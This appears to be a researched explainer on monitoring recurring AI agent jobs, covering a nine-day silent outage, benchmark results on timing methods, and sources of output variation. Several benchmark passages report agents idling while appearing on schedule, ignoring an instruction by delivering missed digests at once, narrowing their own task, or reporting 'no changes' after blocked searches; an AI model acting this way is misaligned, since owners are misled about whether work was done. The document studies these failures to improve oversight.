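In late October 2026, a usage cap stopped three of the four agent jobs on one machine for nine days. The details here come from a single account, written by an AI agent that runs on that machine. The scheduler keeps its records for only about two weeks, so an outsider can no longer check the count.

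The four jobs together ran 24 times a day. At the 11:00 run on October 24, the provider behind three of them began rejecting every request because the account had reached its cap. Each of their runs started on time, sent its request, was rejected and ended about four seconds later. This continued until the 7:00 run on November 2. In that time, the three jobs failed 182 times without completing a run.

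The fourth job, which built software, lost three runs to the same cap. It then used a second provider and completed 28 runs while the other three jobs produced nothing. These figures are at least consistent, since 24 runs a day for eight days and 20 hours should give about 212 runs, and 182, 3 and 28 add up to 213.

Nobody received an alert. The emails sent by working runs stopped, and so did posts to a blog that one of the agents kept. The scheduler recorded the time and status of every failure, but no person or program read those records. Throughout, a small script that needed no model ran successfully every half hour on the same scheduler.

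The first run after the rejections ended, at 9:00 on November 2, detected the outage by checking the scheduler's database. That check would have worked on the first day too, but the agent that performed it depended on the same provider as the jobs it was checking. Three days later the cap stopped another 16 runs over 20 hours, and the first run to get through again detected the outage.

### Which monitor would have raised an alarm

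A monitor for this machine could listen for a signal at the start of each run, wait for a completion signal, or compare the runs that should have happened with those that did (reconciliation). The outage shows clear differences between these methods. The times below assume that a completion signal may be up to an hour late and that reconciliation runs every morning at 9:00 without using a model.

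| Monitor | Result during the outage | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Signal at the start of each run | All 182 signals arrive | Never |
| Completion signal for each job | The signal is missing from the first failed run onwards | About 12:00 on October 24 |
| Reconciliation with runs that started | Every expected run has a match | Never |
| Reconciliation with runs that produced checked output | The gap shows at the first comparison | 9:00 on October 25, after about 19 failed runs |

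A start signal alone would have done harm here if somebody had taken it as a sign that the work was done. Together with a completion signal, it helps locate a fault. If neither signal arrives, the scheduler or the machine has probably stopped. If only the start signal arrives, the run began and then failed.

Healthchecks, a monitoring program for scheduled jobs, can combine the two. *Measuring Script Run Time*, a page of its manual, explains that a start signal sets off a timer, and the job counts as down if no success signal follows within a grace time that the user sets. With the completion signal alone, Healthchecks marks a job as late if the signal hasn't arrived when it is due, then marks it as down and sends an alert once the grace time runs out. The grace time has to be longer than a normal run, or slow runs will set off false alarms.

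Even the completion signal could have failed if all four jobs had shared it, because the fourth job's 28 completed runs would have kept resetting it. It could also have failed if it were sent whenever a session ended, since the three Japanese runs that never fetched their repository ended normally and would have sent it too. A separate script should send the signal after checking the output, for instance by confirming that a digest with today's date exists and isn't empty.

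That check should not be too strict. If the script withheld the signal whenever the eight-section digest lacked a section, the owner would get four or five alarms a month by chance alone and might learn to ignore them. On a Claude Code cloud task, the owner also has to allow the monitoring service's address, because a blocked request would suppress the signal and cause a false alarm, though the owner will notice this mistake.

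Reconciliation can cover many jobs at once, but its usefulness depends on what counts as a run. *Scheduled Workflows Fail Silently* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a program that monitored 526 schedules in 122 public GitHub repositories. When GitHub disables a schedule, no run fails, and the badge on the project's page stays green because it shows the result of the last run. The program therefore checks GitHub for when each schedule last fired and reads the expected interval from the schedule. It reports any schedule that GitHub has disabled or that is overdue by more than a set margin.

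Mikhalev deliberately counts every run that started, whether or not it passed. An earlier version counted only successful runs, so it treated jobs that failed every day as jobs that had stopped. Separating the two helps find the cause, but because the program counts failed runs too, it would have reported nothing during the nine-day outage. It also needs a second check on results.

The program also skips any schedule that has never fired, because it measures lateness from the last run. It would have missed the job that nobody added to Wu's crontab. Only a comparison with a separate list, such as Wu's registry, could reveal that job.

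After the second outage, the machine's agent set up a simpler alarm. Every hour, a script that uses no model reads the scheduler's records and emails the operator if three runs have failed within three hours. The rule would have sent an email about four hours after the first failure when replayed against the records of the first outage. It suits jobs that run many times a day, but a daily digest can't fail three times in three hours, so its owner would need an alarm at the first failure.

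The script also runs on the scheduler it monitors. If the machine goes down, no failures are recorded and the script doesn't run. Sending a completion signal to a service on another machine covers that case, because the service raises an alarm when the signal doesn't arrive.

### "Nothing to report" and "nothing was done"

Some recurring tasks, such as watching a price or security notices, should send a message only when something changes. OpenAI's *Automations* says that Codex, the company's coding agent, adds a run's findings to the user's inbox and archives runs that have nothing to report. Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT can also finish without posting an update. OpenAI notes that these runs still use the plan's allowance, so a drop in the allowance shows that a model ran but not that it found its sources.

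A completion signal alone doesn't show whether a run did its work, because a run with nothing to report has no digest for a script to check. Such a run needs to leave some other record. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents on a schedule, requires an agent that decides no action is necessary to call a tool named noop (short for "no operation") with a message explaining why. The agent has other tools for reporting missing programs or data.

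If the agent finishes without producing any of the expected outputs, the system treats the run as incomplete and, by default, opens a failure report. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* states that silence does not count as an intentional noop. The system also ignores noop messages such as "test" or "placeholder", because an agent's first call is often just a test of the tool.

This distinguishes a run that deliberately reported no action from one that crashed, but the explanation still comes from the agent. GitHub therefore labels such runs "reported_no_action" and says the label does not independently verify that the agent completed the task. If a blocked search returns an empty list, an agent may mistakenly report that nothing has changed. The disk tool in Wu's assistant made the same kind of error when it recorded a macOS refusal as a normal, empty result.

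It can be hard to tell whether a scheduled run has done its work. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes an agent called Architecture Guardian, which checks Go and JavaScript code for structural problems every weekday at about 14:00 UTC. On May 20, in a run that GitHub presents as a model of good behaviour, the agent reported that no such files had changed in the last 24 hours and that it had skipped the scan. The run took five and a half minutes and used 123,000 tokens.

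During that run, the network rules blocked three of the agent's eight requests. GitHub's article treats this as friction that the agent worked around, and the conclusion may well have been right. But the article does not identify the blocked requests, so one of them could have been part of the search for changes. The time and tokens used don't show whether it was, because an agent could use both retrying a request that will never succeed.

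A report of no changes can be accurate for the period it covers and still miss changes made since the previous run. If an agent runs on Friday afternoon and next on Monday afternoon, but always looks back only 24 hours, the Monday run covers changes since Sunday afternoon and misses any code changed on Saturday.

The most useful evidence that a run did its work is a short record of what it examined, written by ordinary code rather than by the model. For a news watch, the record could give the period covered, the number of sources tried, how many responded, the number of items received and the date of the newest. "20 sources tried, 20 responded, 164 items, none relevant" indicates a quiet day. If no source responded, the run did not do its work, whatever the model concluded. A price watch can record the current price on every run, even when it has not changed.

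For a task that can go weeks with nothing to report, the owner can also add a test source that publishes a new item every day. The run must record this item but not send it to the reader. If the item is missing from the record, the task has probably stopped reading its sources.

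## Eight tasks run over simulated weeks in ReLiveGym

Wu's assistant and the machine with the nine-day outage each went through their weeks only once, so nobody can say how the same weeks would have gone with another model or another way of starting the runs. A simulation allows that comparison. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of eight tasks that replays real news, market prices and Reddit posts on a simulated clock. Eight language models worked through the same weeks. Each combination of task, model and way of starting the runs had three to six trials, where a trial is one pass through the whole simulated period and contains many runs.

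An agent can see only what was public at the current simulated time. The clock advances only when the agent waits, not while it works. All the material dates from March 2026 or later, after the models' training data ends, so a model can't recall an election result or a share price.

The agent starts with an instruction that gives the task, the scoring rule and the end date. It also has a hard spending limit, apparently $20 a trial, and receives a daily summary of how much is left. If the money runs out, the trial ends early. On the six tasks that need no browser, the software deletes the oldest history once the context exceeds 60,000 tokens, but it always keeps the instruction.

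The spending limit ruled out the most expensive models. Two of the eight models, Terra and Luna, are from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. Terra is a mid-priced model for everyday work, and Luna is the cheapest in the series. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) places both below the flagship, Sol.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Length | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily digest | List ten popular posts from the previous day on ten Reddit forums about AI | 30 days | Each listed post that drew at least 50 comments; a missed day scores zero |
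| Market price check | Report three prices every hour | 14 days | A price within 0.05% of the median across exchanges |
| Web filing | Enter companies' financial filings in a web form | Two months | A correct record by the next opening of the New York Stock Exchange |
| Web broker operations | Place protective orders and answer demands for collateral on a web portal | 14 days | Meeting a deadline of two or four hours |
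| Forecast portfolio | Keep probabilities up to date for 60 questions | 31 days | Accurate probabilities for as long as a question is open |
| Resolution detection | Recognise from the news that events have settled a question | 45 days | A correct claim close to the moment of settlement |
| Breakout news detection | Warn of abrupt price moves in prediction markets | Four weeks | The right direction, less than 24 hours ahead |
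| Popularity prediction | Pick new posts that will draw at least 50 comments | 30 days | An early pick; credit falls to zero after six hours |

A score of 100% on the digest means ten qualifying posts arrived every day. The score does not measure the layout or the quality of any summary. On a day with 30 popular posts, two digests could both receive full marks without having any posts in common.

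### Three ways of deciding when to act

The simplest method is a sleep tool. After delivering Monday's digest, the agent works out the time until Tuesday's and asks to sleep for that long. Nothing else will wake it, so if it asks for three weeks instead of one day, it sleeps for three weeks.

With the second method, the agent writes a watcher, a Python program that can use the same tools as the agent and wakes the model when something needs attention. For the digest, the watcher could wait until morning and then wake the model, or it could do the whole job itself, since a few lines of code can fetch yesterday's posts, keep ten with at least 50 comments and deliver them. Terra probably did something like this, since a trial cost $0.27 with a watcher, compared with $4.38 with the sleep tool and $5.73 with scheduled jobs. Its digests were perfect under all three methods. The risk of using a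 watcher this way is that a mistake in the program recurs every day.

The third method uses scheduled jobs, as do most of the recurring tasks described so far. A fixed timetable starts the agent, once a day for the digest, and the agent does its work and exits. The agent can add starts but can't change or remove the basic timetable, so it can't delay or skip a scheduled start, though it can still do nothing once started.

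All three methods let an agent act at any time, but the comparison slightly favors scheduled jobs. Jin and colleagues chose the basic timetable for each task, so an agent using scheduled jobs starts with a sensible interval, while an agent using either of the other two methods has to find one. Some of the advantage of scheduled jobs in the results below therefore comes from having a person choose the interval.

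### Routine work

Most of the models could produce the digest reliably for a month. These are their average scores, in percent:

| Model | Sleep tool | Watcher | Scheduled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 100.0 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 99.9 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.9 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
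| MiniMax-M3 | 97.7 | 89.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 95.4 | 67.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4 | 81.7 | 95.6 |

With scheduled jobs, five of the eight models were perfect in every trial, including Gemini-3.5-flash-lite, which was among the weakest on the tasks that need judgement. With a watcher, it averaged 67.8%, but its scores varied so much between trials that two must have been perfect while the third was about 3%, the equivalent of one good digest in the month.

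On the price check, the same model scored 99.8% with a watcher, 57.0% with the sleep tool and 37.1% with scheduled jobs. The task requires a report every hour for 336 hours. A working watcher program can fetch and send the prices without calling the model, while with scheduled jobs the model has to do this correctly 336 times.

Terra, Gemini-3.5-flash and Qwen3.7-plus all scored 100% on the price check with watchers. DeepSeek-V4-flash averaged 54.7%, with a standard deviation of 50.7 points between trials, which suggests that its programs either worked or hardly worked. Having the model write a program makes sense for a job this mechanical, provided somebody checks the first few outputs.

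The sleep tool lowered scores most on web filing. Agents sometimes did no meaningful work for entire days, and a filing earns credit only if its record is in the system by the next market opening. Terra scored 23.3% with the sleep tool and 83.1% with scheduled jobs, while DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 25.9% and 82.5%, respectively.

On the broker task, four of the eight models had higher average scores with scheduled jobs, and the other four did better with the sleep tool. These averages, from Jin and colleagues' full results, don't support their claim that scheduled jobs were also better across models on this task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.8% with scheduled jobs and 28.6% with the sleep tool, while Qwen3.7-plus scored 71.7% with scheduled jobs and 90.0% with the sleep tool. The result for web filing is much clearer.

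### Forecasts that grew more extreme

Seven of the eight models made worse forecasts when scheduled jobs woke them than when they used the sleep tool. The forecast score compares a model with a simple rule that gives every question a 20% chance of "yes", the share of questions that ended that way. Matching the rule scores 0, perfect forecasts score 100, and forecasts worse than the rule score below 0. Terra scored 34.2 with a watcher, 16.6 with the sleep tool and −5.4 with scheduled jobs.

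With scheduled jobs, the agents woke most often and repeatedly moved their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. Because the score squares errors, it penalises confident mistakes heavily. An agent that raises a forecast from 80% to 95% loses seven times as much if the event doesn't happen as it gains if it does. The event therefore has to happen seven times out of eight for the agent to break even.

Revising a forecast can improve it. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), two agents recorded their probabilities as they researched a question, and their forecasts generally improved, although higher confidence did not always mean a better forecast. Those agents were gathering evidence at each step, whereas an agent that runs on a schedule may find nothing new and still have to decide whether to change its forecast.

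*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in a three-month replay of world news. When searches found only weak or stale evidence, agents with access to their earlier notes often kept a sensible forecast. Agents without the notes were more likely to reason from scratch and move too far towards a plausible alternative that the evidence did not support. An instruction to change a forecast only in response to new evidence might help, but Jin and colleagues did not test one.

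An agent on a fixed timetable can also miss the best time to act. One prediction market in the breakout task was on whether 2026 would pass without a cut in US interest rates, and a US jobs report was due on March 6. A Terra agent with the sleep tool woke at midnight, anticipated the report and slept until 13:40. It then predicted that the price would fall, and the price dropped one minute later. A Luna agent on a six-hour timetable woke at 12:05 and predicted a rise. Agents planned around the report in only four trials. None of those trials used scheduled jobs, although agents with scheduled jobs could have added a start at the right time.

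### Why trials with the same setup differ

Some of these averages come from trials with very different scores. To find the source of the differences, Jin and colleagues took the five strongest models on each task and divided the variance of their scores into four parts: the choice of model, the timing method, the interaction between the two, and the variation between trials that share both a model and a method. An interaction arises when the best method depends on the model.

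On popularity prediction, the better timing method depended on the model. Terra scored 65.1 with a watcher and 18.8 with scheduled jobs, while DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 36.3 with a watcher and 54.3 with scheduled jobs. This interaction between model and timing method accounts for 38% of the variance on the task. The choice of model accounts for 44% of the variance on resolution detection, and the timing method accounts for 31% on web filing.

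On every task, however, the largest share of the variation was between trials with the same setup. That share can be the largest even when the total variation is small. On the digest, trials with the same setup typically differed by less than two points for the five strongest models. The standard deviation was 22 points on web filing and 26 on the broker task.

Some of this variation comes from single decisions, such as whether to send an alert, that can go either way by chance. These differences tend to cancel out over many decisions. Other variation comes from behaviour that affects a whole trial, such as an agent repeatedly sleeping too long, forgetting its instruction or using up its budget early. A longer trial doesn't cancel this out, because the behaviour continues.

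The price check shows how much the second kind can matter. Luna averaged 68.2% on it with the sleep tool. If each of the 336 hours had succeeded or failed independently at that rate, the standard deviation between trials would have been about 2.5 points, but it was 42.9. Independent hourly failures can't produce a spread that large, so some trials must have gone wrong for long stretches.

Scheduled jobs gave the most consistent results on six of the eight tasks. On the price check, the standard deviation among the five strongest models was 4.7 points with scheduled jobs and 27.5 with the sleep tool. The two exceptions were breakout and resolution detection, where the timing method made almost no difference to consistency.

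A successful one-week trial of a recurring task is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If the agent keeps its history from run to run, the trial is better evidence about that agent and its habits than about a second agent with the same model and instructions. Comparing several fresh starts would show how much the result depends on early luck.

### Lapses and lasting habits

In the worst digest trial that Jin and colleagues describe, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the sleep tool delivered the digest normally each morning for a week and then slept for three weeks. On the last day it tried to deliver all the missing digests at once, although its instruction forbade this.

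The software had not deleted the instruction, so the agent could have read it again at any point. *Vending-Bench* (2025), an earlier simulation of a vending-machine business, similarly found that agents' breakdowns were not directly related to the context filling up. Evidently, a model may not follow an instruction weeks later even if the instruction is still in its context.

In another trial, with scheduled jobs, the agent decided on its own to "wait until more comments are settled before notification" and so missed notifications. The schedule had started the agent on time, but the agent had changed the scope of its task, for a reason that might have seemed sensible to someone reading its notes.

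Other agents settled into a poor routine at the start. On popularity prediction, agents with the sleep tool tended to choose a sleep interval early and keep it, and its weekly median changed by less than an hour over the trial. One Qwen3.7-plus agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while others that woke every six hours scored 38. The score is F1, which combines the share of picks that were right and the share of popular posts that the agent found, and it gives more credit for early finds.

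The long interval explains only part of that gap. Credit for a post falls steadily to zero over six hours. If posts arrive evenly, an agent that wakes every six hours can earn, on average, half the credit for each post, and one that wakes every 12 hours can earn a quarter. Doubling the interval would therefore roughly halve the available credit, but the score fell by a factor of seven.

The most complete failure was a Qwen3.7-plus agent with scheduled jobs, which did nothing each time it was started, although its scheduler would have shown no missed runs. Goel and colleagues had a similar problem in their first attempts. DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only moved the clock forward, so the researchers had to add a prompt encouraging those models to update their forecasts.

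Stronger models can also fail to recover from poor initial forecasts. Goel and colleagues gave several agents, including some that used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same poor set of initial forecasts. The agents had three months of news to correct them, and learned from resolved questions that their scores were negative. None brought its score back up to zero, the score for making no forecasts.

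Agents can also misjudge time in the opposite direction from the Haiku agent. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gave agents monitoring tasks that lasted up to 40 minutes. With a sleep tool, GPT-5.4 often slept for only a few seconds at a time and sometimes gave up before the expected event. It completed 56 of 100 tasks at a median cost of $4.65. With a tool that monitored the page and woke the model when a stated condition seemed to be met, it completed 69 at a median cost of $0.48.

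Remembering to do something later is difficult for agents even over one week. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight models on tasks that fell due during a simulated week of other activity. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, reached an F1 of 65.1%, and no strategy worked best for every model.

In ReLiveGym, the Haiku agent's digest stopped abruptly after a good week, and the Qwen agents did badly throughout. None of the failures described here was a steady decline, but an owner who first looks closely in week three could easily think a task had deteriorated when it had never worked properly.

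### Learning from results, and keeping the best of three

On two of the tasks, breakout detection and popularity prediction, an agent can soon see whether it was right. Jin and colleagues used these two tasks to test two remedies with Luna and Qwen3.7-plus under all three timing methods.

The first remedy was outcome memory. After each simulated day, a separate process wrote down what the agent had predicted, what had happened and figures such as the number of false alarms. The agent then read these notes along with its other context. The second remedy was to start three agents at once and accept each day's output only from the agent with the best record so far. To save money, the software dropped weaker agents on days 2 and 7.

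Keeping the best of three agents improved popularity prediction in all six combinations of model and timing method, and cost 1.61 times as much on average. The score for Qwen3.7-plus with the sleep tool rose from 23.9 to 32.1, and the standard deviation between its trials fell from 13.4 points to 5.4. This makes sense if agents choose their habits early, because the software can then drop an agent whose bad habit shows up in the first few days. The method gave no consistent benefit on breakout detection, where Jin and colleagues did not find the same early failures.

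Outcome memory improved popularity prediction in five of the six combinations. Its effects varied more than those of keeping the best of three, from a gain of 16.5 points for Qwen3.7-plus with scheduled jobs to a loss of 6.3 for Luna with the sleep tool. Jin and colleagues conclude that memory alone may not be enough to make an agent abandon a poor strategy. But its average gain was about eight points, slightly more than that from keeping the best of three. The trials were too few, and differed too much, to show which remedy is better.

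Memory also used up some agents' budgets sooner, so keeping extra notes can mean fewer days of output on a task with a spending limit. Without memory, Qwen3.7-plus with a watcher got through 86% of the popularity period before its money ran out, compared with only 56% with memory.

In a third experiment, a coding agent rewrote the forecaster's software every three days, after seeing which of the forecaster's alerts had been right. With Sol as the coding agent, the average score on breakout detection rose from 11.2 to 13.3, though the trials varied too much to be sure of an improvement. With Luna, it fell to 7.3. Luna had written rigid rules based on a handful of past events, including 47 exceptions that copied the form of headlines it had already seen, and these rules failed on the next three days' news. Wu's fixed rules for proofreading digests had the same weakness.

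Someone with an ordinary news digest could copy the best-of-three method by starting three versions and keeping the best one after a few days. They would have to read all three to choose, because a digest, unlike a popularity forecast, can't be checked against comment counts.

### How far the results carry over

The choice of cheaper models matters less for recurring tasks than it would for difficult one-off work. OpenAI's *Advancing the price‑performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) recommends Luna for high-volume work, and someone who needs a price checked every hour has good reason to use a cheap model. But the results don't show how often a top model would oversleep or adopt a poor routine.

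A longer simulation suggests that stronger models have some of the same problems. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run an online shop for 365 simulated days, with two chances to act each day. In the Hermes agent framework, Qwen3.7-Max took effective action at 62% of these chances early in the year and 37% late in the year. Sol stayed almost fully active in Hermes until February, the ninth month, and then fell to about 80%. In a simpler framework, it stayed active nearly all year.

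These are real declines over time, unlike the failures in ReLiveGym. Some of them started with a single mistake. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. A Qwen3.7-Max agent misremembered the end date and stopped filling empty places in its shop with 83 days left. But a shop differs from a digest because each decision changes what the agent has to work with the next day.

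The simulated clock removes some of the faults described in the previous sections. In ReLiveGym, every scheduled job starts on time, no computer goes to sleep, and no news arrives while the model is working. ReLiveGym also gives agents the end date and the scoring rule, which owners of real tasks seldom provide. The Haiku agent could leave its digests until the last day only because the run had a fixed end date.

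The clock also skips the time between runs, so a simulated month takes much less time than a real one. Jin and colleagues could therefore compare many trials while keeping the model as nearly the same as possible. For the same reason, their results can't show what happens when a provider changes the model halfway through the month.

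## The same question put to GPT-4o every three hours for three months

Only a study in real time can show whether a hosted model answers differently at night than in the afternoon, or in October than in August. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested this in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* by giving a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. The average score did not decline, but they report that it rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles. Judging whether those cycles are real requires knowing how much the answers to one prompt vary regardless of when it is sent.

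### Temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature T sets how strongly the draw favours high scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the model is about to write the heading of a digest's last section, and only three words are possible:

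| Next word | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| Calendar | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Diary | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | under 0.01% |

At temperature 1, the heading would be something other than "Events" on about ten days out of 30. If the code that splits the digest into sections recognised only "Events", the reader would lose that section on those days, even though the model and prompt had not changed. At temperature 0.2, this would happen about once in 150 days. But a low temperature only makes the highest-scoring choice more frequent, so if "Calendar" scored highest, lowering the temperature would make the section disappear almost every day.

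### Why outputs vary even at temperature zero

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should therefore always give the same text, but on most hosted services it doesn't.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the main cause to the other people using the service. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

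To save time, a service processes many users' requests together in batches of varying size, and its software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for each size. A request that shares its batch with three others may therefore have its numbers added in a different order from one that shares it with 30. A common explanation for differing results is that the many processors on a chip finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, every result was identical.

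The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. They matter when two tokens have almost the same score, say 2.000 and 1.999, because rounding can then change which one scores higher. After that, the two texts may differ more and more, since every later token depends on the ones before it.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so responses can differ in wording without differing in substance.

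When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted this method. According to *LLM-42* (2026), people still use it mainly for debugging and verification, because it slows every user's requests. In one test, a single request that needed repeatable output cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the slowdown. Its system takes 4% to 17% longer per token than normal, whereas the existing repeatable modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. This helps people who run their own models, but users of hosted services usually can't turn on repeatable output.

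Output at temperature zero can also vary because many services store the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the same beginning comes in again, which changes how the software groups its sums. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies this effect by sending requests one at a time, to rule out the effect of batches. This reuse could well affect recurring tasks, which open with the same instructions on every run. A fixed seed doesn't remove either source of variation. It makes the random draws repeatable, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, but has no effect on rounding.

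### Sixteen runs of the same financial task

In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), Khatchadourian and Franco, both at IBM, measured how often five models give exactly the same output when a task is repeated. They chose three tasks that a bank might automate: answering questions about companies' annual filings, writing short client summaries in a fixed format, and turning plain questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. Outputs counted as consistent only if they matched letter for letter. The number in most of the models' names is their size in billions of parameters.

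| Model | Filings, T = 0 | Filings, T = 0.2 | Database queries, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0% | 56.3% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 25.0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The 12.5% for GPT-OSS-120B is two runs out of 16, with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 36.0%, so the true rate is low but not precisely known. The two small models' perfect scores are also uncertain, because the interval for 16 out of 16 extends down to 80.6%. A model with a 10% chance of producing a different text on each run would still have an 18.5% chance of a perfect score.

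Size can't be the whole explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, although Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that inconsistency at this size is a property of the model's architecture and recommend small models for regulated work. Llama-3.3-70B was perfectly consistent on two of the three tasks, and Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts from a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B by changing only the software that ran it. Khatchadourian and Franco also say that GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 12.5% regardless of configuration, although it reached 31.3% on database queries at temperature 0.2. That is the difference between two and five matches in 16 runs, which could easily be chance.

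Output length probably matters too. Two runs have more chances to differ when the text is longer, and a database query is usually much shorter than a list of a bank's main risks.

A news digest doesn't need to match letter for letter from one run to the next. Khatchadourian and Franco also checked whether the outputs cited the same filings and gave the same figures to within 5%. When Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about filings at temperature 0.2, between 0% and 37.5% of its runs differed in these ways, depending on the conditions, so some of the variation was in the content as well as the wording.

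### No decline in three months

Tschisgale and Wulff used a problem from the German Physics Olympiad. It describes two batteries and two bulbs connected in different ways and gives four statements about how long the bulbs will stay lit, only one of which is correct. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly, so choosing the correct statement and one wrong one should score 0.75. Random guessing would average 0.5. The researchers chose a problem of medium difficulty because a model that always succeeds or always fails shows no variation.

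The snapshot (gpt-4o-2024-08-06), the prompt and the temperature of 1 stayed the same throughout. The study lost nine sessions to a technical fault at the beginning of October, which left 693 sessions and 6,930 answers. The mean score was 0.632, and the standard deviation of individual answers was 0.260.

The scores showed no significant trend over the three months (p = 0.303). If the sessions varied independently, the data would rule out a fall of more than about 0.03 points in that time, or roughly 5% of the mean score.

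This recurring task was very simple. Every query was the same, and the model read no notes or history from earlier runs, so nothing could accumulate from one run to the next. The result covers only one problem, and it can't show whether OpenAI changed anything while keeping the same snapshot name.

### A reported rhythm of days and weeks

To look for cycles, Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten answers from each session and applied Fourier analysis, which treats a series of numbers as a sum of regular waves and measures the strength, or power, of each. To test for a 21-hour cycle, for instance, it compares the scores with a 21-hour wave to see whether they tend to be high at its crests and low at its troughs. The analysis repeats this for many periods.

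Random scores will match any wave a little by chance. To reduce the effect of chance, Tschisgale and Wulff cut the series into overlapping stretches of about 22 days, analysed each one and averaged the results. They also shuffled the scores 1,000 times, which destroys any real rhythm, and counted a peak as significant if it was higher than 95% of the shuffled results for the same period.

Six peaks passed, but none was at 24 hours, where one would expect a daily rhythm. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm that changes over the week. Multiplying a wave that repeats once a day by one that repeats once a week produces waves with 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles a day, or periods of 21 and 28 hours. A daily rhythm that isn't a smooth wave also has shorter components, of 12 and 8 hours, which the weekly cycle splits in the same way.

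| Observed peak | Nearest period that this explanation predicts |
|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 7 days |
| 5.5 days | 7 days |
| 30.9 hours | 28 hours |
| 21.0 hours | 21 hours |
| 9.6 hours | 8.4 or 11.2 hours |
| 8.6 hours | 8.4 hours |

The 21-hour and 7.3-day peaks fit the predictions well. Tschisgale and Wulff treat the 5.5-day peak as part of the weekly one and attribute the gap between 30.9 and 28 hours to the analysis's limited resolution. The 9.6-hour peak is harder to explain. They give 9.2 hours as a predicted period, but their formula yields 11.2 hours for that component, and in cycles per day the observed peak lies halfway between the two nearest predictions.

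Tschisgale and Wulff calculate that the six waves together account for 20.3% of the variance in the session averages. The sum of the waves varies by 0.139 points from its lowest value to its highest, about 14% of the scale. They conclude that the patterns are "not merely statistical artifacts".

There is good reason to doubt this, because the analysis tested about 87 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false peak. Scores with no rhythm would produce about four false peaks on average, and six or more about a quarter of the time.

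The total variance is also evidence against a large rhythm. Single answers have a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten should have a variance of 0.260²/10, or about 0.0068, by chance alone. The published powers and the 20.3% figure imply that the actual variance was about 0.0069. If a real rhythm had accounted for a fifth of it, the variance would have been about 0.0082. Nearly all the movement in the series is therefore consistent with chance variation in averages of ten answers.

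The 20.3% is so high because the calculation includes all of each significant wave's power, even the part that random scores would have produced anyway. Six peaks as low as the lowest one would still have added up to 18%.

A small rhythm could still exist. To test for one, researchers could fit the six waves to the scores from the first half of the period and check whether they predict the scores in the second half. Tschisgale and Wulff have published the data needed to do this.

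### What one run a day would show

Even if the rhythm is as strong as reported, the owner of a daily task would have almost no chance of noticing it. The standard error of a ten-answer average is 0.260/√10, or about 0.08. Two of these averages taken at the same moment would typically differ by about 0.09, which is two thirds of the difference between the best and worst times.

A daily task produces only one answer a day, and individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.260, nearly twice the difference between the best and worst times of day. Someone who already knew those two times would need about 55 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With one run a day at each time, that would take almost two months.

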